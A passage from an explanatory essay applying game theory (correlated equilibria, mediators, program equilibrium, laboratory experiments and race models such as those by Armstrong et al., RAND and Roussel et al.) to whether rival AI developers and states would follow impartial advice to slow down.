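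A rival's assurances are less useful than an impartial adviser's. In the trust dilemma, B does better when A restrains, whatever B does. B gets 4 instead of 0 if it restrains, and 3 instead of 2 if it races. B would therefore ask A to restrain even if B planned to race. An adviser with no stake in the outcome lacks this motive, though the parties have to believe it has no stake.

Mutual racing, the other equilibrium of the trust dilemma, also satisfies the obedience condition, and an adviser that publicly forecast a race could help cause one. So an adviser can use the condition to identify which recommendations could hold, but not which of them the parties will expect each other to follow.

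### Advice that works because each side hears only its own part

If both parties race at full speed, the result may be so bad that each would rather fall behind than race against a racing rival. The game is then what theorists call chicken, after two drivers who head towards each other and each hope that the other will swerve. Aumann's example has these payoffs, with the actions renamed:

| | B restrains | B races |
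|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each party wants to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races. The two outcomes in which exactly one party races are therefore Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each party independently restrains with probability 2/3. The expected payoff from restraint is then 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67, and the expected payoff from racing is also 2/3 × 7 = 4.67. But both parties race one time in nine, and each then gets nothing.

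An adviser can do better by choosing "both restrain" half the time, "only A races" a quarter of the time and "only B races" a quarter of the time, and telling each party only what it should do itself. Suppose A hears "race". It knows that B has heard "restrain", so obeying pays 7 and disobeying pays 6. Suppose A hears "restrain". B has heard "restrain" with probability ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = 2/3 and "race" with probability 1/3, which gives

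obeying: 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67
disobeying: 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0 = 4.67.

A has no reason to disobey, and by symmetry neither does B. Each party expects a payoff of ½ × 6 + ¼ × 7 + ¼ × 2 = 5.25, because the adviser never tells both to race.

This is the most that such advice can achieve if the adviser treats both parties alike. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review named after Aumann's 1974 article, gives a general formula for the best probabilities, which produces these in this game. If the adviser recommended mutual restraint more than half the time, a party that heard "restrain" would be confident enough of its rival's restraint to race. Even at one half, A does equally well whether it obeys or disobeys that advice. A cautious adviser could lower the figure to 48%, with 26% on each of the other outcomes. Obeying would then be strictly better,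 and each party would still expect 5.22. Aumann's version gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, for an expected payoff of 5.

Each party must hear only its own part of the recommendation. If both heard all of it, "both restrain" would fail, since each would race to get 7 instead of 6. A public coin toss could decide who races, but that averages only 4.5. The adviser can publish its probabilities and reasons, but it has to keep each draw secret. This secrecy partly conflicts with the requirement that impartial advice be visible to all. It also makes the scheme vulnerable to espionage, because a party that learned its rival had been told to restrain would always race.

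The advice must also arrive before anyone has made a binding commitment. If A has already bound itself to race, B's best reply is to restrain, and A gets 7 instead of 5.25. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns of "commitment races" for this reason. In chicken, each driver does best to throw out the steering wheel first, provided the other can see it, but if both do so, they crash. Greater transparency can help catch dangerous commitments early, but it also makes them more useful, because a threat can only deter a side that knows about it.

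The obedience condition also applies to a scheme from the Center's agenda for avoiding war. Two countries dispute a territory, and instead of fighting they let a war simulator that both trust draw a winner, with the same odds as a real war. Both avoid the damage of a war, but without enforcement the loser of the draw will accept the result only if war would be worse for it than surrender. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the odds are even, and the winner of the draw is ready to fight. The loser gets nothing by surrendering. If a war would do 10 of damage to each side, the loser expects 50 − 10 = 40 by fighting, so it fights. If the damage would be 60, it expects 50 − 60 = −10, so it gives way.

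### Handing the choice to a third party

A mediator with the power to act for players can succeed where advice fails. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study a mediator that asks players for the right to act on their behalf and follows a rule they know in advance. Any player can refuse and act for themselves.

Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator promises that if both parties sign up, it will restrain for both. If only one signs up, it will race on that party's behalf. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the game becomes:

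| | B restrains | B races | B signs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A signs up** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A can't do better than sign up, whatever B does. If B stays out, A gets the same by signing up as by racing, because the mediator then races on A's behalf. If B signs up too, A gets 3 instead of 1. The same is true for B. Neither party needs any confidence in the other, whereas they would need two-thirds confidence in the trust dilemma.

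B has a reason to sign because the mediator will race for A if B doesn't. If the mediator restrained for A whether or not B had signed, B would stay out, race and get 5. Forges and Ray discuss a weaker arrangement in which players bind themselves to a fixed random plan before they learn which actions it will assign them. The plan doesn't change if someone refuses to join, and they note that in games where each player has only two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, it achieves nothing that ordinary recommendations couldn't.

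In an AI race, each company would have to give the mediator real control over whether a large training run goes ahead. A company that signed up and then trained a model in secret would still get a payoff of 5, so the mediator would need to control all of that company's relevant computing power. The companies would also have to believe the mediator's promise to race on behalf of a lone signatory, which is awkward for a mediator meant to reduce the danger.

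When there are more parties, some of them might leave together. Tennenholtz reports that in a symmetric game with n players, a mediator can secure the highest total payoff against any group of up to k deserters if k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides n. For six identical parties, this guarantees safety against groups of up to three, because 3! is 6, but not against groups of four, because 4! is 24. A particular game may still be safe against groups of four. Real companies and states aren't identical, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

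A mediator that can pay but cannot act for anyone has a smaller effect. Tennenholtz shows that by promising payments under certain conditions, it can make an outcome the best choice for everyone without having to pay in the end, but only if that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In the trust dilemma, it could insure each party against being left behind by promising it 2.5 points if it restrains while the other races. Restraint would then earn more points than racing whether the other party restrains (4 against 3) or races (2.5 against 2). Both parties would restrain, so the mediator would never have to pay.

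In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to pay each party more than 2 points every time both showed restraint. The two payments would total more than the 4 points that the parties together gain by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint, so someone else would have to fund part of the payments. Insurance looks more practical, at least for companies, because money might compensate for their losses. An insurer could not offer what a state would want if it feared for its survival.

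### Programs that read each other

Parties can sometimes bind themselves without a mediator. Suppose each party submits a computer program that chooses between restraint and racing on its behalf, and each program can read the other before choosing. A stable pair of such programs is called a program equilibrium. In the simplest one, both parties submit a program that chooses restraint if the other program is identical to itself and races otherwise. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace this equilibrium to several authors, including Tennenholtz in 2004.

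When both submit the matching program, both restrain and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races, and A gets at most 1. The table for the mediated game applies here too, with "submits the matching program" in place of "signs up", because the program, like the mediator, makes one party's restraint conditional on the other's.

But it is easy to break. Two programs that follow the same rule will fail to match if they differ by a single character, and both will race. An adviser with no power could still help by publishing one text for everyone to copy. Choosing the text is a coordination problem, and public advice is good at solving those.

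Researchers have also looked for programs that cooperate with partners unlike themselves. Some cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. Another, proposed by Oesterheld, cooperates with a probability of 1% and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Against a copy of itself, it starts a chain of simulations, each running the next, until one of them, on average the hundredth, lands on the 1% chance and cooperates. Each program in the chain copies the one it simulates, so both players cooperate. A rival that always raced against this program would get 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, less than the 3 it could get by submitting a copy of it.

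All this assumes that the program the rival reads is the one that makes the decision. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments and inspect each other's inner workings, so it wants more research on program equilibrium. Today people run the companies in the AI race, and a board can revoke a published conditional promise after a rival has relied on it. Handing the decision to software would prevent this, but the board could then no longer correct a mistake in the software.

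Transparency also does not guarantee that the parties will cooperate, because two programs that always race are in equilibrium too. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to find this simpler solution, both in program games and in repeated ones. The theory shows that cooperation would be stable once the parties reached it, but does not settle how they would reach it.

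Parties can also bind themselves by giving up options in small steps, as in nuclear disarmament. Each side gives up a little and continues only if the other does the same. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that the steps must be scheduled so that neither side ever gains by stopping partway. This isn't always possible, and working out whether it is in a given game may take an impractical amount of computation. Neither side has to reveal how it makes decisions, as it would with a program, but each must be able to verify that the other has given something up.

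### Do people follow the advice?

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people follow recommendations that theory expects them to follow. Typically, subjects play a small game for money, and the experimenter suggests what each should do without enforcing it. *Credible assignments in coordination games* (Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992) is an early example. The theory tested in these experiments predicts that advice will work only if it agrees with the players' self-interest (Kuang and colleagues, 2007). When several equilibria agree with self-interest, only an experiment can show whether people will follow advice towards one that seems poorer or riskier than another.

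The closest test of the trust dilemma is *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, which builds on the 1992 experiment. Its subjects played a stag hunt in which one equilibrium paid everyone more and the other was safer. Most failed to reach the better equilibrium without a recommendation, but most reached it every time when they were given one. It made no difference whether the recommendation was strictly common knowledge or only nearly so. This is encouraging for an adviser because real parties could never be certain that every rival had heard and understood a message.

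Players don't always follow advice to play an equilibrium, though. Brandts and Macleod (1995), in *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, suggested different equilibria to subjects to test self-enforcement directly. In simple one-stage games, it mattered whether an equilibrium was "perfect", roughly meaning that it would survive small mistakes by the other players. Subjects also paid attention to what they would get if someone left the suggested path. An adviser to competing AI developers should expect the same caution. A plan that is safe only if no rival ever makes a mistake is a poor candidate, even if it meets the obedience condition exactly.

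Private recommendations in chicken-like games have had more mixed results. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2006) tried to bring about a correlated equilibrium with payoffs that no mixture of Nash equilibria could provide. Their recommendations worked better when subjects played against computers that always followed them than when subjects played against people. The advice and the payoffs were sound in both cases, so doubt about the other player seems to have held the subjects back.

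Forges and Ray review later experiments, including a game of chicken run by the economists Duffy and Feltovich in 2010. Subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that met the obedience condition and 53% of those that did not. With two actions to choose from, 53% is close to what ignoring the advice would produce. Subjects could therefore largely tell good advice from bad, but they still disregarded a quarter of the good advice. In the earlier trust dilemma, 75% obedience would be enough for two parties, since it is above the two-thirds threshold, but not for six, since the chance that all five others obey would be only 24%.

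Another experiment, by Bone and colleagues, suggests how one player's disobedience weakens another's reason to obey. In their game of chicken, each player got 14 points if both yielded and 2 if both pressed on. If only one yielded, that player got 11 and the other got 17. As in Aumann's device, the experimenters were equally likely to recommend any of the three outcomes in which at least one player yielded. They chose the payoffs so that a player who ignored either recommendation would lose 3 points on average if the other player obeyed. Yet subjects obeyed 75% of the recommendations to yield and only 65% of those to press on.

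One possible explanation is that a player told to "press on" may gain nothing by obeying. The player knows that the other has been told to "yield", but if the other obeys only 75% of the time, pressing on is worth 0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 2 = 13.25, and yielding is worth the same, 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 11 = 13.25. The subjects may not have reasoned this way, and some may just have preferred the more cooperative action. Either way, the result is mildly encouraging for advice that asks for restraint.

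People were far less willing to bind themselves to a plan in advance. Georgalos and colleagues used games with a single, fairly poor equilibrium and offered pairs of subjects a random plan that would pay both more on average if both accepted it. Fewer than 10% of pairs did. About 70% of subjects accepted a lottery with the same prizes when they could choose it individually, so risk alone doesn't explain the refusals. Forges and Ray suggest that subjects disliked a plan under which they would fail to "win" in two cases out of three. If the leaders of AI companies care as much about beating their rivals, they may not sign a plan just because it leaves everyone better off on average.

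Whether subjects followed advice also depended on how it was worded and who benefited from it. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017) found that more subjects coordinated when the recommendation named an action than when it came in a code they had to interpret, especially if they faced a new partner each time. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gurdal (2018) varied how unequal the payoffs were in a game with two equilibria, where each player preferred a different one. Subjects followed the recommendation less often as the payoffs became more unequal, and also when they had less to lose by disobeying.

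None of these games was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the theory predicts that advice to cooperate will fail. Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005), in *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, tested a game closer to it, a modified public goods game played repeatedly. In the standard version, each player gains by keeping their own money, although the group does best if everyone contributes. The experimenters sent all players the same non-binding message about what to do. Such messages could help, but even groups of four struggled to keep following the message that asked everyone to contribute equally to reach the best result for the group.

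## Is restraint in each side's interest when it must choose once?

Whether advice to hold back can work depends on whether the AI race is more like a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma played once. The numbers in the earlier tables only illustrated the difference, but several researchers have built models that derive the payoffs from quantities people can at least argue about, such as how much speed a party gains by neglecting safety, how much the winner gains, and how bad a disaster would be. In the models below, each party chooses once, without seeing the others' choices.

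### Buying speed with risk

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

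A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill mostly decides the race, and a small µ means a team can overtake more skilled rivals by taking risks.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. Against this, it now runs an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

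s = µ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if µ is at least en. Adding teams raises the danger because each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own victory unsafe, while the gain from overtaking stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

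| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% |

Knowledge of capability increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. With e = 1, it sets its safety level equal to that lead, because the second team could then overtake only by dropping all precautions, which would gain it nothing. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

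Adding rivals can lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, the winner is rarely a weak team, and only weak teams cut corners. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Less enmity always lowers the risk. In the two-team case above, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts it from 33% to 19% when capabilities are private, and from 42% to 23% when they are public.

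In both cases where teams know something, the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions. An agreement on complete safety would therefore remove the danger without changing the order of finish, and Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out. But in this model the agreement isn't self-enforcing, because a team close behind can gain by breaking it.

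The result about knowledge suggests that an adviser could increase the danger by publishing even an accurate ranking of the competitors. This doesn't count against inspections in general, because the harmful information is about capability. The teams in the model never learn one another's safety levels, so the model doesn't show what would happen if inspectors reported only whether each party had taken the agreed precautions. Competitors may also already have much of the harmful knowledge. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. By 2026 Amodei could estimate how many months apart the leading American companies were.

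### When the danger outweighs the prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, model the race as a single choice by two identical countries. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

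A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game, if c is the larger. Despite its title, then, the report supports either reading of the race, depending on the numbers.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, before subtracting c. If c is 1, each country does best to accelerate whatever the other does. If c is 2, each country gets 6 if both hold back, 5.6 if it alone accelerates, 4 if both accelerate and 2.4 if it alone holds back. Each therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

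The model also shows how much trust each country needs. Restraint always gives up the 1.6, but it prevents c only if the other country holds back too. If p is the probability that it will, restraint is the better choice when p × c > 1.6. A country that puts c at 2 must therefore be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back, compared with more than 40% if it puts c at 4. Evidence of a greater danger makes an adviser's task easier both by turning the game into a trust dilemma and by lowering the confidence that restraint requires.

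The model is harsher than it needs to be because it assumes that a single racer brings the whole cost c on both countries. A country that holds back against a racing rival therefore prevents nothing, and mutual racing is always stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second racer added more than 1.6 to the cost, each country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The model also leaves out differences between the countries and the possibility that a country could benefit from coming second and learning from the leader's mistakes.

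### Does a bigger prize bring a bigger danger?

The RAND model sets the prize and the danger independently. Katzke and Futerman argue that they rise together, at least for superintelligence. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require it to defeat nuclear deterrence and arrive so suddenly that no rival could catch up. But a nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its owner would have little time to learn how to control a system able to overpower armies. And if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, so an American project could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

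In the RAND notation, this means that c grows with A − B. If c = k(A − B), the prize cancels out of the condition, and the game is a trust dilemma whenever k is greater than 0.5 − x. Since 0.5 − x is always below 0.5, a danger equal to half the prize would be enough to make the game a trust dilemma, however large the prize. An official who argued that the stakes were too high to slow down would have to explain why the danger doesn't grow with the stakes.

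Katzke and Futerman illustrate their view with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is better when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), so each state needs to be only about 11% sure of the other's restraint. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support cooperation. That conclusion depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, each state would need to be 50% sure, and if it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Which of the two readings is right therefore depends on how well a lone racer would do.

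They assume that states care above all about survival, which keeps the lone racer's payoff low. A government that also wanted supremacy for its own sake would value racing alone more highly. Even a state that wants only to survive may race, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as loss of control, it will build. To change that decision, an adviser or an inspection regime would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%.

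### How bad would loss of control have to be?

Roussel and colleagues calculate the point at which restraint becomes the better choice. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Anyone can check the mathematics, so these ties matter more for the choice of numbers than for the formulas.

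Two states each choose to pause or to race. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage and has the same role as enmity in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues. That model set the value of a disaster at 0, so a disaster could never be worse than losing to the most hated rival. Here, loss of control gives both states −C, where C can be any size, so a state may fear loss of control far more than defeat.

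The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ (in this section's formulas, e is now the mathematical constant 2.718). Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Extra speed helps less when σ is greater.

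A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) between two equal states (P = 0.5) with σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C. Racing alone is therefore worse than pausing together when C is above 1.59, the first threshold.

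The second threshold, for pausing against a racer, is 8.86. It is much higher because a state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of victory and does little for safety. The racer will probably win, so the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12%.

When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, each state wants to do whatever the other does. At C = 2, a state does better to pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause too. That threshold falls to 48% at C = 3 and 20% at C = 5. An adviser is useful in this range if it can make each state confident enough that the other will pause. At lower values of C neither state would follow advice to pause, and at higher values both would pause without it.

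Roussel and colleagues call these ranges "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever they expect of each other. At parity, Preemption lies below the first threshold, Trust between the two, and Safe Harmony above the second. A fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead.

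Changing the assumptions moves the thresholds a good deal:

| Two equal states | Pause beside a pausing rival | Pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C ≥ 0.76 | C ≥ 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C ≥ 0.81 | C ≥ 5.91 |

With σ = 0.2, racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 68%, so it is less tempting. With W = 0.7, a state that loses without a catastrophe still gets a payoff of 0.3, perhaps because the winner shares some of the benefits or can't fully dominate the loser. Either change roughly halves the fear of catastrophe needed for a stable mutual pause.

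### A leader and a laggard

Suppose one state is ahead and would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader is willing to pause alongside its rival once C reaches 0.39, but the laggard is willing only once C reaches about 2.79. The laggard's threshold is higher because the leader would probably win a slow, safe contest, and racing is the laggard's best chance of avoiding that outcome. A mutual pause therefore depends on how much the laggard fears loss of control.

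When its fear reaches 4.31, the leader becomes willing to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard will then pause too, since its own fear is above 2.79, and mutual pausing becomes the only stable outcome. Reassurance matters only between 2.79 and 4.31, a much narrower range than at parity.

If the leader's chance is 90%, it will pause against a racing laggard once C reaches 0.97, but the laggard will keep racing against a pausing leader until C reaches 3.66. Subversion lies between those values, with a cautious leader and a reckless laggard. Reassurance can't help here, because the laggard races precisely when it is sure the leader will hold back.

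Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level, but their formulas suggest a slightly different result for these values of W and σ. Preemption ends at C = 1.59 at exact parity and extends furthest, to about C = 3.1, when the leader has a 79% chance of winning. A moderate lead, such as American companies now seem to have over Chinese ones, could therefore be a worse starting point for a pause than no lead.

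In the earlier example of unequal parties, the leader refused an agreement. Here a pause preserves the lead, so the laggard objects. Whoever drafts a proposal for both sides has to know whether the pause would preserve the lead, because that determines which side will need persuading.

### When the parties disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states hold the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas already show what one such difference would do. Suppose again that the two states are equal, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but A puts C at 3 and B puts it at 1. Both would race. B would race even if A paused, because it expects 0.57 from racing against a pausing rival and 0.5 from pausing with it. A would pause if B did, but its C is well below the 8.86 needed for it to pause alone.

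Both sides would still prefer a mutual pause to this result. By their own estimates, A would go from −0.025 to 0.5 and B from 0.275 to 0.5. So a common strategy passes the gain test but fails the self-enforcement test. Only one side causes the failure, and reassuring B about A's intentions can't fix it.

An adviser can change B's estimate of the danger. Raising B's estimate of C from 1 to 1.59 would only just be enough, because B would then pause only if it were certain that A would pause too. At 2, B would need to be 79% sure, as before. An adviser would therefore have to convince B both that loss of control is worse than it thought and that A will hold back.

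C is also partly a judgement of value, but the chance of losing control is a question of fact. Let r be that chance for a racer, 15% in the model so far, and keep the speed gained by racing the same. A state at parity will then join a mutual pause if

r × (1 + C) ≥ 0.388.

A, with C = 3, joins if r is at least about 10%, and B, with C = 1, joins if r is at least about 19%. Good evidence that the true risk of racing is 20% would lead B to join without any change in what it cares about. Evidence that the risk is 8% would lead A to race too. An impartial adviser would have to report either finding, so it might not recommend slowing down.

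The sides could also disagree about W or the state of the race, and the effect of an honest answer would be just as uncertain. Under the same formulas, a laggard that learned it was further behind than it thought would become less willing to pause. Roussel and colleagues suspect that, as in the older model, mutual pausing is stable in more cases when states are unsure who is ahead.

### Are the numbers credible?

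The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. An earlier survey's estimate of the total chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The 15% figure lies between these estimates, but the surveys covered the risk from advanced AI in general, while the model requires the difference that racing makes to that risk.

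The model also treats a pause as perfectly safe, which favours pausing. If superintelligence built slowly still carried a 5% risk, racing would add 10 percentage points to the danger rather than 15. Oddly, s sets both the risk of racing and, through B, the speed gained by racing, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. Nobody has measured σ or this relationship between risk and speed for AI. The thresholds are best read as showing the direction and rough size of each factor's effect.

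The actual parties' values of C are no easier to determine. On this scale, victory is worth W = 1 and total subordination to a rival is worth 0, so C = 1.59 means that catastrophe is 1.59 times as far below subordination as victory is above it. C is far above every threshold here for someone who considers extinction incomparably worse than defeat, and 0 for someone who considers death and domination equally bad.

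Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates are rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Several governments then founded AI safety institutes. But Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium at present.

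This evidence is about fear, whereas C is a ratio between fear and the value of winning. If a government becomes both more afraid of AI and more eager to win, C may not change. Public opinion is also a poor guide to what a government will decide. The paper points out that an American administration plays a domestic game on a four-year cycle, which can favour choices that are bad for the country in the long run. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that a government may not share the worries of the public, or even of company leaders.

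The model also simplifies the race in two ways that matter for a proposal to all sides. It has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would shrink the range in which a pause is stable. It also gives players only two choices. Roussel and colleagues think a third, developing AI with more attention to safety, might be reasonable under very specific conditions. That option is close to the pacing that Amodei and others called for.

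### How much would the winner really gain?

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier in each of these models. With two equal states and σ = 0.1, the first threshold falls to zero when W is about 0.39. If W is lower, a state would join a mutual pause even if it thought loss of control no worse than total subordination. So a good argument that victory is worth less than people think could encourage restraint as much as a good argument about danger.

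*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) offers several such arguments. Advocates of racing tend to assume that some level of AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below that level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the lead may be what matters. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength may also still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a very intelligent system can't produce quickly.

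A large lead may also be hard to keep. Advancing the frontier may get steadily more expensive, while followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced states. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb a data centre.

However, AI might begin to improve itself so fast that a small lead became an enormous one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and an owner who has lost control has no advantage over anyone. They admit that none of this is conclusive. AI could, for example, protect a lead by improving the defences of its owner's computers. Sabotage also lowers the value of winning, but it does so by making the race more violent.

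Their four payoff tables show the effect of each consideration in turn. The first is a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing. Each party gets 3 if both show restraint, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. The second table lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race. The third lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 to reflect doubts about the winner's advantage. Racing alone and mutual restraint now have the same payoff, so a party with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. The last table raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because rivals that cooperate can work on safety together and are less likely to go to war. Only then does the game become a trust dilemma, in which restraint is a party's better choice if it thinks the chance that the other will also show restraint is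 more than one in three.

They say that only the order of these numbers is meaningful, so the tables summarise their judgement but don't test it. Across the tables, arguing that the prize is smaller and the danger greater brings the parties close to cooperating, but they also need the benefits of cooperation to get there. The argument isn't wholly independent support for the moratorium model either, since Leonard Dung also co-wrote the paper on that model.

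Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic because, they argue, a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. That may well be true, but a model in which each side moves once, without seeing the other's move, excludes such responses. They also wrote in July 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments invested little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Fourteen months later, the heads of the biggest AI companies endorsed slowing down, which makes the claim that there was no race harder to maintain about companies than about governments.

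### What happens after a pause?

The two arguments for a trust dilemma rely on different ideas of restraint, because they reach opposite conclusions about the same state. Katzke and Futerman's best example of a party that would hold back is a survival-minded state, which considers domination by a rival as bad as loss of control. In the moratorium model with W = 1, that state has a C of 0 and the formulas imply that it should race, which makes it the clearest example of a party that wouldn't hold back.

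When both states pause in the moratorium model, they are still racing, but more slowly. One of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and when W = 1 the other still gets nothing. Katzke and Futerman have in mind an agreement under which neither state builds it, so neither comes to dominate the other.

The second kind of pause stops both states. Suppose each values the resulting peace at v, where a safe victory is worth 1. A state that breaks the agreement has no competitor, so it is certain to win. It keeps control 85% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C, and it does better to keep the agreement if v is higher than that. With C = 0, peace has to be worth more than 85% of a victory, and a state that wants only to survive might well value it that highly. With C = 3, peace only has to be worth more than 40% of a victory.

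This condition does not depend on the size of the lead. If both sides value the peace equally and each expects the other to stop, the laggard has the same reason as the leader to join a real halt, even if it would refuse to join a slow race it expected to lose.

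## Can restraint last when the sides watch each other over time?

A party may hold back because speeding up today could lead its rivals to speed up tomorrow. The one-shot models leave out this reason for restraint. Whether it works depends on how soon the rivals would notice and whether they could still respond.

### The threat of a renewed race

Suppose two parties play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every month, and both follow the same rule: hold back as long as everyone has held back, and race for ever after the first breach. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. A party that cheats gains 2 points in the month of the breach (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every month after it (1 instead of 3). Let δ be the weight it gives to next month's points compared with this month's, which is below 1 if it is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon. Cheating doesn't pay if

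2 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

If the others take k months to discover the breach, the cheater gains an extra 2 points in each of those months before its losses begin, so the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. The threat would deter a party with a δ of 0.9 if its rivals needed six months to catch it, but not if they needed seven.

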